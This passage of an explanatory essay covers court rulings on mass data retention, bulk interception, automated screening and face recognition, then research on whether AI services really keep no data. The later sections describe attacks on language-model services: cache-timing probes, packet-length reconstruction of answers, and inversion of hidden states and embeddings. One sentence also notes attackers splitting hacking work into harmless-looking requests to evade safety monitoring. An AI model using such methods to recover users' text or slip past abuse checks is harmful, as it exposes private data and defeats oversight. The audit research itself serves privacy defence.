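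The judges reasoned that this danger comes from combining data. If the storage arrangements rule out a detailed profile, the interference is not serious, and fighting ordinary crime can justify it. The ruling, reproduced in *CJEU Case C-470/21 / Judgment* (2024) by the EU's fundamental rights agency, suggests that providers can achieve this by keeping names, IP addresses, and traffic and location data in "genuinely watertight separation". Hadopi may use the data only to identify a suspect, and its officials may not follow that person's browsing. A court or independent body must review the case before officials link a repeat offender to the titles of the shared works, and the review cannot be fully automated. An outside body must also check the system regularly. In *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, EDRi doubts that internet providers' current storage meets these conditions.

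Separation may no longer work against a capable model. Valentina Lana and Aziz Huq, in Verfassungsblog's *Spillovers and Unexpected Interactions* (2025), suspect that AI analysis will often allow accurate inferences about identity from IP addresses alone. They do not test this, and they are discussing pairs of source and recipient addresses, which travel together across the network, whereas the Court had in mind data stored separately. Mildebrath and González Vidal report a more relevant objection from the scholar M. Rojszczak, who argues that the judges gave too little weight to the authorities' ability to combine data and draw inferences.

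Separation works by withholding whatever links one table to another, such as a customer number. Someone who obtained both tables might still be able to match them, much as Lermen and colleagues matched forum accounts. With telecoms records, they could compare times and places, for example by looking for a phone that stops moving each evening just as a home connection becomes busy. The forum results suggest, but do not show, that this would work.

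But a model cannot compare data it does not have, so AI adds little if nobody outside the provider ever holds two of the tables. What matters then is who can get access. The weak point is the provider, which must be able to link an address to a name to answer lawful requests. eucrim's summary of the ruling lists a requirement that the linking process must not undermine the separation between the tables.

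Location data is a harder case because one table can be enough to identify someone. If it shows a phone leaving the same house every morning and spending the day at the same office, anybody with a street map can work out whose phone it is. This became a more pressing problem on 3 September 2026, when Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the CJEU, proposed extending the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), states could then order general retention, subject to strict conditions, if watertight separation of the data prevented precise conclusions about private lives.

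Szpunar still found the Belgian provisions before the Court unlawful because they require no such separation and let companies decide in some circumstances what to keep and for how long. The law firm Matheson, in *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms*, sees a shift from asking what data companies keep to asking how they keep it, and finds no express separation rule in Irish law either. Szpunar argues partly on practical grounds that the present case law forces companies to maintain a different data set for each purpose, which raises the risk of leaks. Berthélémy and Lund reply that the Court created this complexity itself by weakening a simple ban.

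His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they adopt it, general data retention to fight crime would become lawful, and protection would depend on keeping databases separate. For location data, that would be a poor substitute for the current limit unless the rules also split up each person's location history.

New legislation may change the rules first. The European Commission planned to propose an EU retention law by the middle of 2026, but Mildebrath and González Vidal, writing in July, called its prospects uncertain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Many governments do not want the law to include the Court's targeting rule. They prefer limits that vary with the type of data and the retention period, combined with strict rules on access. Some experts advising the Commission suggested targeting access instead of retention. The Meijers Committee,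 a group of legal experts, objects that safeguards on access cannot make up for missing safeguards on collection.

There is little evidence that general retention works. In a 2020 study for the Commission, police forces could not say in how many cases the data had been decisive. A 2026 study of 11 countries did find lower crime after retention laws came in, starting at least a year later. The cause appeared to be deterrence rather than arrests, since people believed the state was watching. In its 2020 ruling, the CJEU counted the same deterrent effect on lawful speech as a reason against general retention.

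### Strasbourg's stages of bulk interception

The CJEU's rules apply when a state makes companies keep or hand over data. Tzanou and Karyda explain that the ePrivacy Directive does not apply if an intelligence agency taps a cable itself without compelling companies to help. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but the Strasbourg court is more permissive than the CJEU.

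*Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) arose from Edward Snowden's disclosures that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was intercepting traffic on undersea cables. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept in bulk to find threats they do not yet know about. Targeted phone-tapping requires reasonable suspicion of the person concerned, but the judges thought this requirement made less sense when searching for unknown threats.

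They described bulk interception as a four-stage process. An agency intercepts communications and keeps them briefly, then applies selectors, which are identifiers or search terms. Analysts examine the selected material, and finally the agency keeps, uses and perhaps shares the results. Article 8 applies throughout, but the interference grows from stage to stage. Intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not a particularly significant interference, while the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst studies one person's communications.

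The Court required safeguards from end to end. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent bodies must supervise the work and review it afterwards. National law must also set out:

- the grounds for authorising interception, and the circumstances in which an agency may intercept someone's communications
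- the procedure for granting authorisation
- the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
- the precautions for sharing it
- the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and the rules on erasing data
- the arrangements for independent supervision and for review after the event

British law failed on three points. A minister, rather than an independent body, authorised the warrants. Warrant applications did not have to state the categories of selectors. Analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal authorisation. Parliament had already replaced the law by the time of the judgment.

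The four stages are based on machines filtering messages and people reading the ones selected. But a language model can read and summarise every intercepted message at the second stage, before the strongest safeguards apply. Courts could treat an instruction to a model as a selector, so that the independent body would have to approve its category. The ruling against Britain over selectors linked to a person would be harder to apply, because an instruction to find people who sound angry with the government is not linked to anyone in particular but can still produce a list of names.

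Tzanou and Karyda fairly describe both the CJEU and the European Court of Human Rights as gradually making bulk surveillance legitimate again. But the CJEU still bans general data retention for fighting crime, while the European Court of Human Rights mostly regulates how agencies carry out bulk interception. EU law treats the European Convention on Human Rights as a minimum, so the CJEU can be stricter.

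### Limits on the analysis itself

Two other rulings deal directly with what a computer may do with data about large numbers of people. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld an EU directive on airline passenger data, but only by reading it narrowly. Under the directive, airlines send passengers' booking records to a police unit, where software checks every passenger against databases and against criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects.

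The authorities may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. On flights within the EU, they may screen all passengers only while the state faces a genuine terrorist threat. At other times they may screen passengers only on selected routes or at selected airports. They may keep all passengers' data for six months, and after that only the data of people whom objective evidence connects with a risk.

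The criteria must be set before screening starts. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention. It was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged a particular passenger, which would make the result hard for the passenger to challenge in court. An officer must also review every match. The judges considered this necessary because reviews in 2018 and 2019 had found that at least five out of six flagged passengers were wrongly matched.

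The ruling's ban on self-learning, read literally, might not cover most of today's models, because developers train them before release and they do not change while they run. The Court's reason for the ban still applies to them, since an officer usually cannot say which features led a large model to pick a particular passenger. I expect judges to follow that reason over the literal wording, but they have not had to choose. Analysts could avoid the problem by using a model to discover patterns and then writing those patterns as fixed rules that a person can read.

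In February 2023, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to link and analyse data they already held. Hesse's police were doing so thousands of times a year with software from the American company Palantir. The court held that such analysis is a separate interference with fundamental rights, even if the police collected all the data lawfully, because it can produce new knowledge about people.

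The seriousness of the interference depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis. If a statute sets no real limits on either, the police may run the analysis only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to a weighty interest such as life, limb or liberty. If the legislature restricts the data and the methods, a lower threshold is enough. Self-learning systems can make the interference more serious. The judges struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

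This approach suits cheap AI analysis better than a rule about collection does, because the police need a stronger reason to use a more powerful tool, wherever the data came from. But it does not make the analysis itself targeted. A danger created by one person can justify searching the records of everyone in a police database, including witnesses, victims and people who once made a noise complaint.

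### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between targeted and untargeted collection in two prohibitions that have applied since 2 February 2025. One bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or camera footage. The other bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification, which mostly means live face recognition, in public places. Police may still use it to search for missing people and particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

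National law must permit the exceptions, and the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except that in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

The word "target" means different things in these two provisions. In the scraping ban it concerns whose pictures go into the database, while in the police exceptions it concerns who is on the list. The software still compares every passing face with that list, so a search for one kidnapper requires computing an embedding for everyone else on the street as well.

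Recorded footage comes under a weaker rule. Police may not run untargeted face recognition searches on it, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. But this rule is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the 2026 amendments postponed from August 2026 to December 2027. The two prohibitions remain in force, as does the police directive's strict-necessity test, which also covers biometric identification. The Act does not cover national security. Its ban on live identification probably does not cover a model that searches for a green coat or a van with a ladder, because such a search does not identify a person from their body or behaviour.

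### When a model chooses the targets

If a model screens everyone's records and the police then collect far more about only the few thousand people it picks out, they can say that this second step is targeted because they chose each person beforehand for a stated reason. European courts have already accepted similar arrangements in airline screening, which narrows all passengers to a short list, and in bulk interception, which narrows a cable's traffic to what analysts read. The CJEU's 2020 ruling also lets states target people based on an indirect link to serious crime, as long as the evidence is objective. A well-tested model might meet that standard more fairly than selecting people by postcode.

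The counterargument is that the authorities found their reason for choosing those people by screening everyone. The 2020 ruling refers to people whom the authorities have identified beforehand, and it rejects measures that affect people with no connection to crime. If screening could supply that connection, the ban on general retention would mean little, because a state could run a model over the whole population and call whatever it did next targeted. American law raises similar questions with geofence warrants, which seek a company's data on every phone near a crime scene, and with the selectors used under Section 702, a foreign intelligence statute.

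The quality of the evidence matters too. In the earlier example of the plotters, only one alert in 112 was correct, which is hardly objective evidence against anyone. After a second model's check, 45% were correct, which begins to look like a reason to investigate. Mildebrath and González Vidal suggest that a future EU law could set standards for human review to guard against this base-rate problem.

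I think it is clearer to treat the screening and the later collection as separate measures, each needing its own justification. The later collection can be targeted if a person has checked the alert and found support for it. The screening remains untargeted however short the resulting list. This matters for telecoms data because the 2020 ruling lets states order automated analysis of everyone's records only when they face a serious threat to national security. Police investigating burglaries could not lawfully do the screening, so they could not rely on it to justify the later collection.

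## Rulings on data that is analysed and deleted at once

Police who screen everyone can argue that nothing happened to the people the system did not flag, because it deleted their data within a second or two. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted this argument in 2008 and rejected it in 2018. Courts and regulators elsewhere have mostly rejected it too, but several of those that did still allowed the system they were reviewing, partly because it deleted data so quickly.

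### Germany's number-plate cases

The 2008 case concerned police laws in the German states of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein. A roadside camera filmed each passing car, software read the number plate, and a computer compared it with police files of wanted vehicles. Several car owners complained that this violated their right to informational self-determination, which limits what the state may do with data about people. The court derives this right from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality.

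The owners won. Neither law specified the grounds or purpose of the checks, and the judges worried that police could easily use the cameras to record people's journeys over a large area. But the judges made an exception, summarised in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008). They saw no interference with the rights of a driver whose plate matched nothing, as long as the system compared the plate promptly and deleted it immediately and without trace. The law had to require this, and the technology had to ensure that nobody could connect the plate with a person. In the judges' view, the danger to a driver began when the police had stored the plate and could act on it.

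In the next case, a man who regularly drove between his homes in Bavaria and Austria asked the courts to stop Bavaria from reading his plates. The cameras secretly recorded each plate with the place, date, time and direction of travel, and a computer compared it with a list of plates chosen for that particular check. The system deleted non-matches automatically. An officer looked at every reported match on a screen and deleted any that the software had misread.

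He lost in three courts. The last, the Federal Administrative Court, reasoned in 2014 that a non-match did not affect anybody's rights, and that his plate could not produce a genuine match because it was not on any list. It therefore never examined whether the Bavarian law was constitutional.

In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the complainant and abandoned its 2008 position by five votes to two. It held that reading a plate and comparing it with a list are two separate interferences, whatever the result and however quickly the data is deleted.

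The judges reasoned that police setting up a camera do not know which passing cars will be on the list, so they have to read every plate to find the few they are after. The judges concluded that checking everyone is the purpose of the measure and that the police have a specific interest in each plate. They did not think it mattered that a computer did the checking, except that automation greatly extends what the police can do.

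The judges also held that the check itself is an impairment, which means that it affects even drivers who never notice it. Drivers may continue unhindered only if the police files contain nothing relevant about them. The judges wrote that in a free society, people can move around without having their movements arbitrarily registered and without having to prove "their integrity as law-abiding citizens".

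Suppose a camera reads 10,000 plates in a morning and the computer reports three matches. Under the 2008 rule, the check interfered with the rights of only those three drivers, but under the 2018 rule it interfered with the rights of all 10,000. Now suppose the officer at the screen finds that the software misread one of the three plates. The lower courts in the Bavarian case disagreed about whether there was an interference in this situation. The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court thought that the likelihood of a misreading was an interference, while the Federal Administrative Court thought it was not, because the officer looked at the plate only to correct the software's reading. The 2018 ruling made this dispute irrelevant, since the result of an individual check no longer decides whether there is an interference.

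Under both rules, the police learn only where two wanted cars are. The 2018 ruling changed who can go to court and what the state has to justify.

### By-catch and red-light cameras

The court kept an exception for data that equipment picks up unintentionally and for purely technical reasons. Collecting such data is not an interference if the system deletes it immediately, anonymously and without trace, and the authorities have no interest in knowing it. The exception goes back to a 1999 case about Germany's foreign intelligence service, whose equipment picked up calls within Germany along with the international calls the service was targeting.

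With AI systems, whether the exception applies could depend on a single instruction. A police microphone used to detect gunshots also picks up conversations that don't interest the police. If someone asks a language model to report threats in the same audio, the police now have an interest in every sentence, even though the microphone and the deletion time are the same.

The judges also distinguished number-plate checks from red-light and speed cameras. Those cameras monitor how vehicles move and take an identifying photograph only after a violation, so the system holds no personal data about drivers who obey the rules. The cameras also target a risky activity that drivers are responsible for, which can justify checks without specific grounds. The judges suggested that a search for uninsured cars might be justified for the same reason. Police may want the same treatment for software that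 detects fights or abandoned bags, but the comparison looks weak if the software works from video that shows recognisable faces, because the system then has personal data before any incident occurs.

### How much deletion counted

However, the judges considered the interference significantly less serious because the comparison took seconds and the system deleted non-matches before anyone knew of them. Number plates are also visible to everyone and, unlike faces, identify people only indirectly. But the police were secretly checking an indefinite number of people who had given them no cause to do so, and the judges concluded that the interference had considerable weight.

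Such checks therefore need a specific reason that a court can review. They must protect something of considerable importance, such as life, liberty or valuable property, and they may not cover an unlimited area. The list must fit the purpose of the check. The police must also document why they carried out the check, since drivers don't know about it and cannot ask.

In practice Bavaria kept most of its powers. The court accepted checks at dangerous places and police checkpoints. Within 30 kilometres of the border it even accepted checks with practically no specific grounds, to make up for the end of border controls inside the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Zwischen modernem Sicherheitsrecht und klassischem Polizeirecht* (2019), a comment published that week, concluded that the court now regarded the measure as much more intrusive but that the consequences had hardly changed. That is fair for police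 powers, but access to the courts changed a lot. The Federal Administrative Court had refused to consider the Bavarian law, whereas any driver likely to pass a camera can now have such a law reviewed.

For deletion to count in its favour, a system also had to reveal nothing about the non-matches. Checking plates against a wanted list meets this condition, but a model asked to describe every driver would produce no non-matches, even if it deleted each picture immediately. The judges noticed in 2008 that a video of a number plate also shows everything else in the picture, possibly including the passengers. At the time, a person would have had to look at the video to learn those details.

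### Automated analysis in EU law

The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment. A French law allowed the intelligence services to make phone and internet companies run automated checks on all their customers' traffic and location data for patterns that might indicate a terrorist threat. The checks were not supposed to collect anything about customers who did not fit the pattern, and identifying those who did required a further authorisation.

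The CJEU held that the companies were nevertheless processing everyone's data on the state's behalf, and that this was separate from any data the services later collected about the people the software picked out. The analysis interferes with fundamental rights regardless of how anyone uses the data afterwards. The court considered the interference particularly serious because the analysis covers people with no link to terrorism and can reveal what they look at online.

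The rulings allow such analysis on the same basic conditions as general retention: a serious threat to national security, a strict time limit and independent review. The criteria must also be specific and reliable enough to identify people who could reasonably be suspected of terrorism, and may not be based solely on sensitive traits such as religion or ethnic origin. Because automated analysis makes mistakes, a person must re-examine every positive result before the authorities take any measure against the individual, including collecting their data in real time. The state must also check regularly that the criteria and databases are still reliable. A model that is right in only one of 112 alerts, as in the earlier example, would have trouble meeting these conditions.

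The French case did not test deletion on its own, because the companies already held the records. A smaller Czech case, C-659/22, came closer to doing so in 2023. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Czech health ministry required certain businesses to check customers' certificates with a mobile app that scanned a QR code and showed whether the certificate was valid. The Court held that this was processing of personal data under the GDPR, which defines processing to include consulting and using data as well as storing it. A doorman who checks a certificate this way is therefore processing data even if he keeps no record of it. The ruling established only that the GDPR applied, and the Czech court still had to decide whether the checks complied with it.

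### Face recognition in Cardiff

English judges have considered the deletion of data in a case about live face recognition. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by the campaign group Liberty, challenged South Wales Police for using the technology on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arms fair in March 2018, where he was protesting. The software compared every face it detected with a watchlist of several hundred people and deleted the biometric data of non-matches almost instantly. As a result, nobody could prove that it had scanned Bridges, and the courts assumed that it had.

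The High Court ruled in 2019 that this momentary processing interferes with private life under Article 8 of the European Convention, even though no person sees the data. The judges rejected the police's comparison with ordinary cameras because the system extracts facial measurements that can identify someone, much as fingerprints do. The remark in *Peck* that unrecorded monitoring does not as such interfere with private life therefore did not help the police. Bridges still lost because the judges found the use lawful and proportionate, partly on the ground that the data was deleted almost instantly.

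The Court of Appeal reversed the result in 2020, finding that the force's policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was also deficient, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges wanted automatic deletion to be a binding part of the legal framework, not just a feature described in a policy document.

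The Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court about proportionality, however. It held that the effect on Bridges was negligible and did not become more serious because the police had scanned many others. By one estimate, the force scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. German judges, by contrast, treated the interference as more serious because it affected a large number of innocent people. The English approach suits a claim by one person, but if everyone scanned sued separately, each would have the same negligible complaint and no court would ever weigh the total effect.

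The police in Cardiff deleted the face measurements but kept the video from the same cameras for up to 31 days. Software could have computed the measurements again for as long as the police had the video, so an officer could technically still have checked a week later whether someone had walked down the street.

### Bunnings and the 4.17 milliseconds

The most detailed ruling on very short retention comes from Australia and concerns Bunnings, the country's largest hardware chain, which ran face recognition in 63 stores between November 2018 and November 2021. *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes the system. Cameras captured the faces of entering customers, and a server in the store converted each face into an embedding in its working memory (RAM) and compared it with a watchlist. According to Pinsent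 Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*, the list contained a few hundred people whom Bunnings had linked to violence or crime. When the system reported a match, an employee compared the two pictures before anyone took action. If there was no match, the system deleted the customer's data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, about a tenth of the duration of one frame of ordinary video.

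In 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the country's Privacy Act by using facial recognition in its stores. She explained in *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision* that even systems that keep data for milliseconds collect sensitive information. Bunnings had collected it without consent or proper notice, probably from hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Bunnings determination*, a factsheet from her office, the OAIC. Kind also thought the benefit was too small to justify scanning everyone, because a watchlist catches only repeat offenders.

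Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considered it afresh and ruled on 4 February 2026. The Act applies when an organisation collects information to include it in a record. Bunnings conceded that a collection has no minimum duration, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*. But it argued that data passing through memory never entered a record. The tribunal held that RAM counts as a record, and that the purpose of capturing the data matters more than how long the company holds it. Bunnings needed every face in memory to compare it. The German judges had reasoned similarly about number plates.

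The tribunal nevertheless decided that Bunnings had not needed consent. The Act allows an organisation to collect sensitive information without consent if it has reason to suspect unlawful activity affecting its business and reasonably believes that collecting the information is necessary to deal with that activity. The tribunal read "necessary" as more than helpful but less than essential. It also asked only whether Bunnings' belief was reasonable, so the belief could pass the test even if others disagreed with it. The stores were large, with several entrances, and sold axes and screwdrivers that people could use as weapons. No other measure could pick out known offenders in the same way.

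Fast deletion was important to the case for proportionality because it left little for a hacker to steal or an employee to misuse. Both sides also agreed that nobody could reconstruct a face from the data in memory. But the tribunal upheld Kind's findings that Bunnings had not carried out a formal risk assessment and had failed to inform customers properly, since a sign saying that video surveillance "may include facial recognition" was not enough.

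Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the ruling as a case study, not as general permission. The OAIC's updated July guidance, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), states that the Act covers images held only in RAM and that scanning every customer is appropriate only against very serious unlawful activity. The OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025) found that the retailer had breached customers' privacy at 28 stores. That similar dispute is still open, and the OAIC expects the tribunal to hold hearings in early 2027.

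On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would bring face recognition to most of its Australian stores, beginning in South Australia in February 2027. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the company promises to delete non-matches within two seconds. That is about 480 times the earlier average, though a maximum and an average aren't directly comparable. On the tribunal's reasoning, the two-second limit makes no difference to whether Bunnings collects the data. It probably makes little difference to proportionality either, provided the data stays in memory.

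### Five million faces in Canada

The Canadian company Cadillac Fairview put small cameras in the information kiosks at 12 of its shopping malls to estimate users' age and gender. The public learned of the cameras in 2018, after a shopper in Calgary noticed face-analysis software on a directory screen. The company argued that it collected no personal information, because the system analysed each image briefly and then deleted it.

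The federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners investigated, and reported in 2020 that Cadillac Fairview's system had indeed deleted the images. But the system had first converted the faces into numerical representations, and a contractor had stored about five million of these in a database. Cadillac Fairview told the investigators it had not known the database existed. The commissioners found that the company had collected personal information, including sensitive biometric data, without valid consent.

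The company deleted the images as promised, but the promise did not cover the data that mattered most for recognising someone. It had not noticed five million stored records in its own system, so it could hardly have assured anyone that there were none, and shoppers had no way to check.

### Deletion as a justification

Of these decisions, only the German one from 2008 allowed immediate deletion to exempt a check from the law altogether, and the court that made it has since changed its position. (American military intelligence does not define data that only momentarily passes through a computer as collected.) Under the other decisions, authorities and companies that delete data immediately still have to justify analysing it, but the deletion makes this easier. It made the interference less serious in Bavaria and helped make the systems in Cardiff and at Bunnings proportionate.

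Both halves of this approach have critics. The clearest argument against applying the law to non-matches at all is the Federal Administrative Court's 2014 reasoning that the police delete the plate, nobody looks at it, and the driver suffers no consequences. Critics could also argue that the word "interference" loses its force if a camera interferes with 10,000 people's rights every morning and judges usually approve. But without a finding of interference, the Bavarian law would have escaped review. Similarly, if the Privacy Act had not covered momentary capture, Bunnings would not have had to inform people who did not match, and its failure to inform customers was one of the points on which it lost.

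Other critics think judges give too much weight to deletion. Sven Lüders, then head of the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, made this objection to the 2008 ruling in *Kennzeichenfahndung vorerst gestoppt*. He imagined cameras that compare every passer-by's face with a database, and argued that many people would avoid places with such cameras, which restricts their freedom even if the system deletes their data. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia told Information Age that Bunnings treats every customer as a suspect until the system clears them.

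The legal scholar Margarita Vladimirova is more concerned about consent. In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, she argues that the ruling makes consent optional whenever a company can describe its surveillance as protective, and that employers and schools could use the same reasoning. She also writes that Bunnings built a searchable database from the faces of everyone who entered. That claim conflicts with the other accounts of how the system worked, but her argument about consent does not depend on it.

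The critics are right that deletion solves only some of the problems. It protects people against hackers, and against police or employees who come back later with new questions. It has no effect on whom the operator puts on the watchlist, which was one of the Court of Appeal's main objections in Cardiff, or on how many innocent people the system flags. The expected number of false alerts is roughly the number of visits, multiplied by the number of people on the list, multiplied by the chance that any one comparison produces a false match. If that chance is one in ten million, a million visits produce about 30 false alerts with 300 people on the list. With 100,000 people on the list, they produce about 10,000, even if the system deletes every non-match within two seconds.

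## Technical tests of AI systems that keep no data

Courts mostly take an operator's word that it deletes data, though Cadillac Fairview did not know what its own system had stored. Large AI models make such promises harder to check, because a request passes through more equipment than a number plate scan does, and some of that equipment keeps copies to save time or money. Several companies have therefore built services designed to be unable to keep data and to prove this to outsiders.

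### Where a request leaves copies

Suppose the city puts a microphone on a station platform and rents a model from an AI company. Software transcribes a conversation between two passengers, and the city's server sends the text to the company with an instruction to report threats. The company's server decrypts the text and splits it into tokens. The model computes long lists of numbers for each token and stores them in a key-value cache, so that the whole conversation doesn't have to be reprocessed for every word of the answer.

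That cache can disappear once the answer is finished. But many requests begin with the same text, as the city's do, because its instruction comes before every transcript. A server that has saved the numbers for the instruction can skip to the new part. Engineers call this prompt caching. Companies have a strong reason to use prompt caching. OpenAI takes 90% off the price of cached input for its GPT-5 models, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026).

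| Place | What it holds | How long it typically lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The transcript and the answer | Until the server overwrites it |
| Key-value cache | The model's numbers for every token | Until the answer is finished |
| Prompt cache | Saved parts of the key-value cache | Minutes to hours |
| Logs and crash reports | Times and errors, sometimes text | As long as the company chooses |
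| Abuse-monitoring store | Whole requests and answers | Often 30 days |
| Search index | An embedding of each passage | Until someone deletes it |
| The answer, and any system that acts on it | Alerts, emails, case files | As long as the city chooses |

If the company later trains a model on the requests, that model may retain some of them too. Someone on the network can also make a copy. Many assistants send their answers one token at a time, each in its own encrypted packet, so each packet's size reveals the token's length. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an experiment by Weiss and colleagues in which a model given only packet lengths reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%.

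The AI company controls most of the places in the table, but the city controls the last one. If the model writes that a man on platform 2 threatened his brother, that sentence goes into a police file, no matter how carefully the company wipes its servers.

### Caches that other customers could detect

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect prompt caches using only ordinary paid accounts. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. If the provider had cached the first prompt and shared its cache between customers, the second answer would tend to start sooner. The researchers compared 250 of these response times with 250 for fresh prompts. They counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tries.

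In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those shared a cache among all their customers. The shared caches let someone who already had a good guess at a text check whether another customer had recently sent it, but the researchers failed to extract unknown prompts word by word. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the problem.

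The providers' fixes have held up only partly. Fahey tested three providers in late 2025 and found that each kept its customers' caches apart when customers connected directly. But many customers go through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which forwards everybody's requests under its own account, so the provider sees a single customer. Through a gateway, caches were shared again at all three providers, although at OpenAI this affected only 4.8% of requests. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found sharing for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested on OpenRouter, which carried about a third of the traffic. On one route they also planted a short text and recovered it without having access to it. The text carried 16 bits of information, about as much as a five-digit number. An attacker learns only that some customer sent the text, and only while it stays in the cache.

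This type of audit can detect a cache because caching changes the bill or how fast the answer arrives. It could not show that a company keeps no logs, because logging changes nothing that a customer can see.

### Stored numbers as a copy of the text

A company could delete every transcript and keep only the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models, two different prompts almost always produce different internal states, so the state determines the prompt. Engineers had often assumed that these states were a lossy summary from which nobody could recover the words.

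The proof considers two prompts, *s* and *s′*, and the distance between the states they produce, as a function of the model's parameters θ:

*h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s′*; θ)‖²

A model consists of smooth mathematical operations, so the difference between its states for two different prompts is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice of parameters has no chance of landing in it. The researchers ruled out the first possibility by constructing one set of parameters for which the two states differ. Developers start training from random parameters, and the usual training steps do not push a model into the thin set. The researchers also compared the states of 100,000 prompts on six models, about five billion pairs per model, and found no two alike.

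They then recovered prompts in practice, getting back every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, in 28 seconds on average. With two larger models, they recovered 50 ten-token prompts without a mistake. They needed the model itself and its internal states at every position in the text, which the company running the service has and an ordinary customer does not. *Shadow in the Cache*, a 2025 paper, considers that attacker, a provider that holds both the saved cache and the model's weights. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering much longer prompts, of up to 4,112 tokens, from internal states.

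The theorem does not guarantee that recovery is easy. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no two prompts with the same state, but the gaps between states can shrink a lot when prompts are long or when engineers round the numbers heavily to save memory. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 settings for adding random noise to stored states as a defence, and none left the states both moderately useful and moderately private.

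Embeddings are more likely to be left behind, because search systems store them on purpose. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from embeddings. In their best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from clinical notes. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. From one OpenAI model's embeddings, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions word for word, ignoring capitalization.

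An attacker would need the stored embeddings, ordinary access to the service that made them, and time to train a model, which here took about 60 hours on five graphics processors. The texts were short, and the health prompts were questions to a chatbot, not medical records, so the rates are weak evidence about longer or more technical documents. That training may not be necessary. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) recovered the main content of texts without training a model for each type of embedding. A city that deleted its transcripts but kept their embeddings would still hold a rough copy of what people said, and sometimes an exact one.

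### Zero data retention and the OpenAI order

AI companies offer business customers an arrangement called zero data retention. In 2025 OpenAI by default kept the text that businesses sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days, to look for abuse. Approved customers could have their text left out of those records. The arrangement did not cover features that need to store data, such as saved conversations and uploaded files. OpenAI could also keep images that its software flagged as child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's version allowed it to keep the results of its safety checks, as well as text where the law or an investigation of misuse required it.

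Safety monitoring is the hardest exception to remove. A classifier can check one request as it passes and keep nothing. But an attacker can split a long hacking operation into hundreds of requests that look harmless individually, and a company that deletes each request immediately cannot connect them. This matters more as models become able to do more of the attacker's work.

Courts can also override a deletion promise. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, most paid versions, and businesses, except customers with zero retention, whose text OpenAI was not storing. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025,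 but the company had to keep those it had already preserved. In November the judge ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues put names to nine of 33 redacted interviews, which gives some reason to doubt that removing those details makes the chats anonymous.

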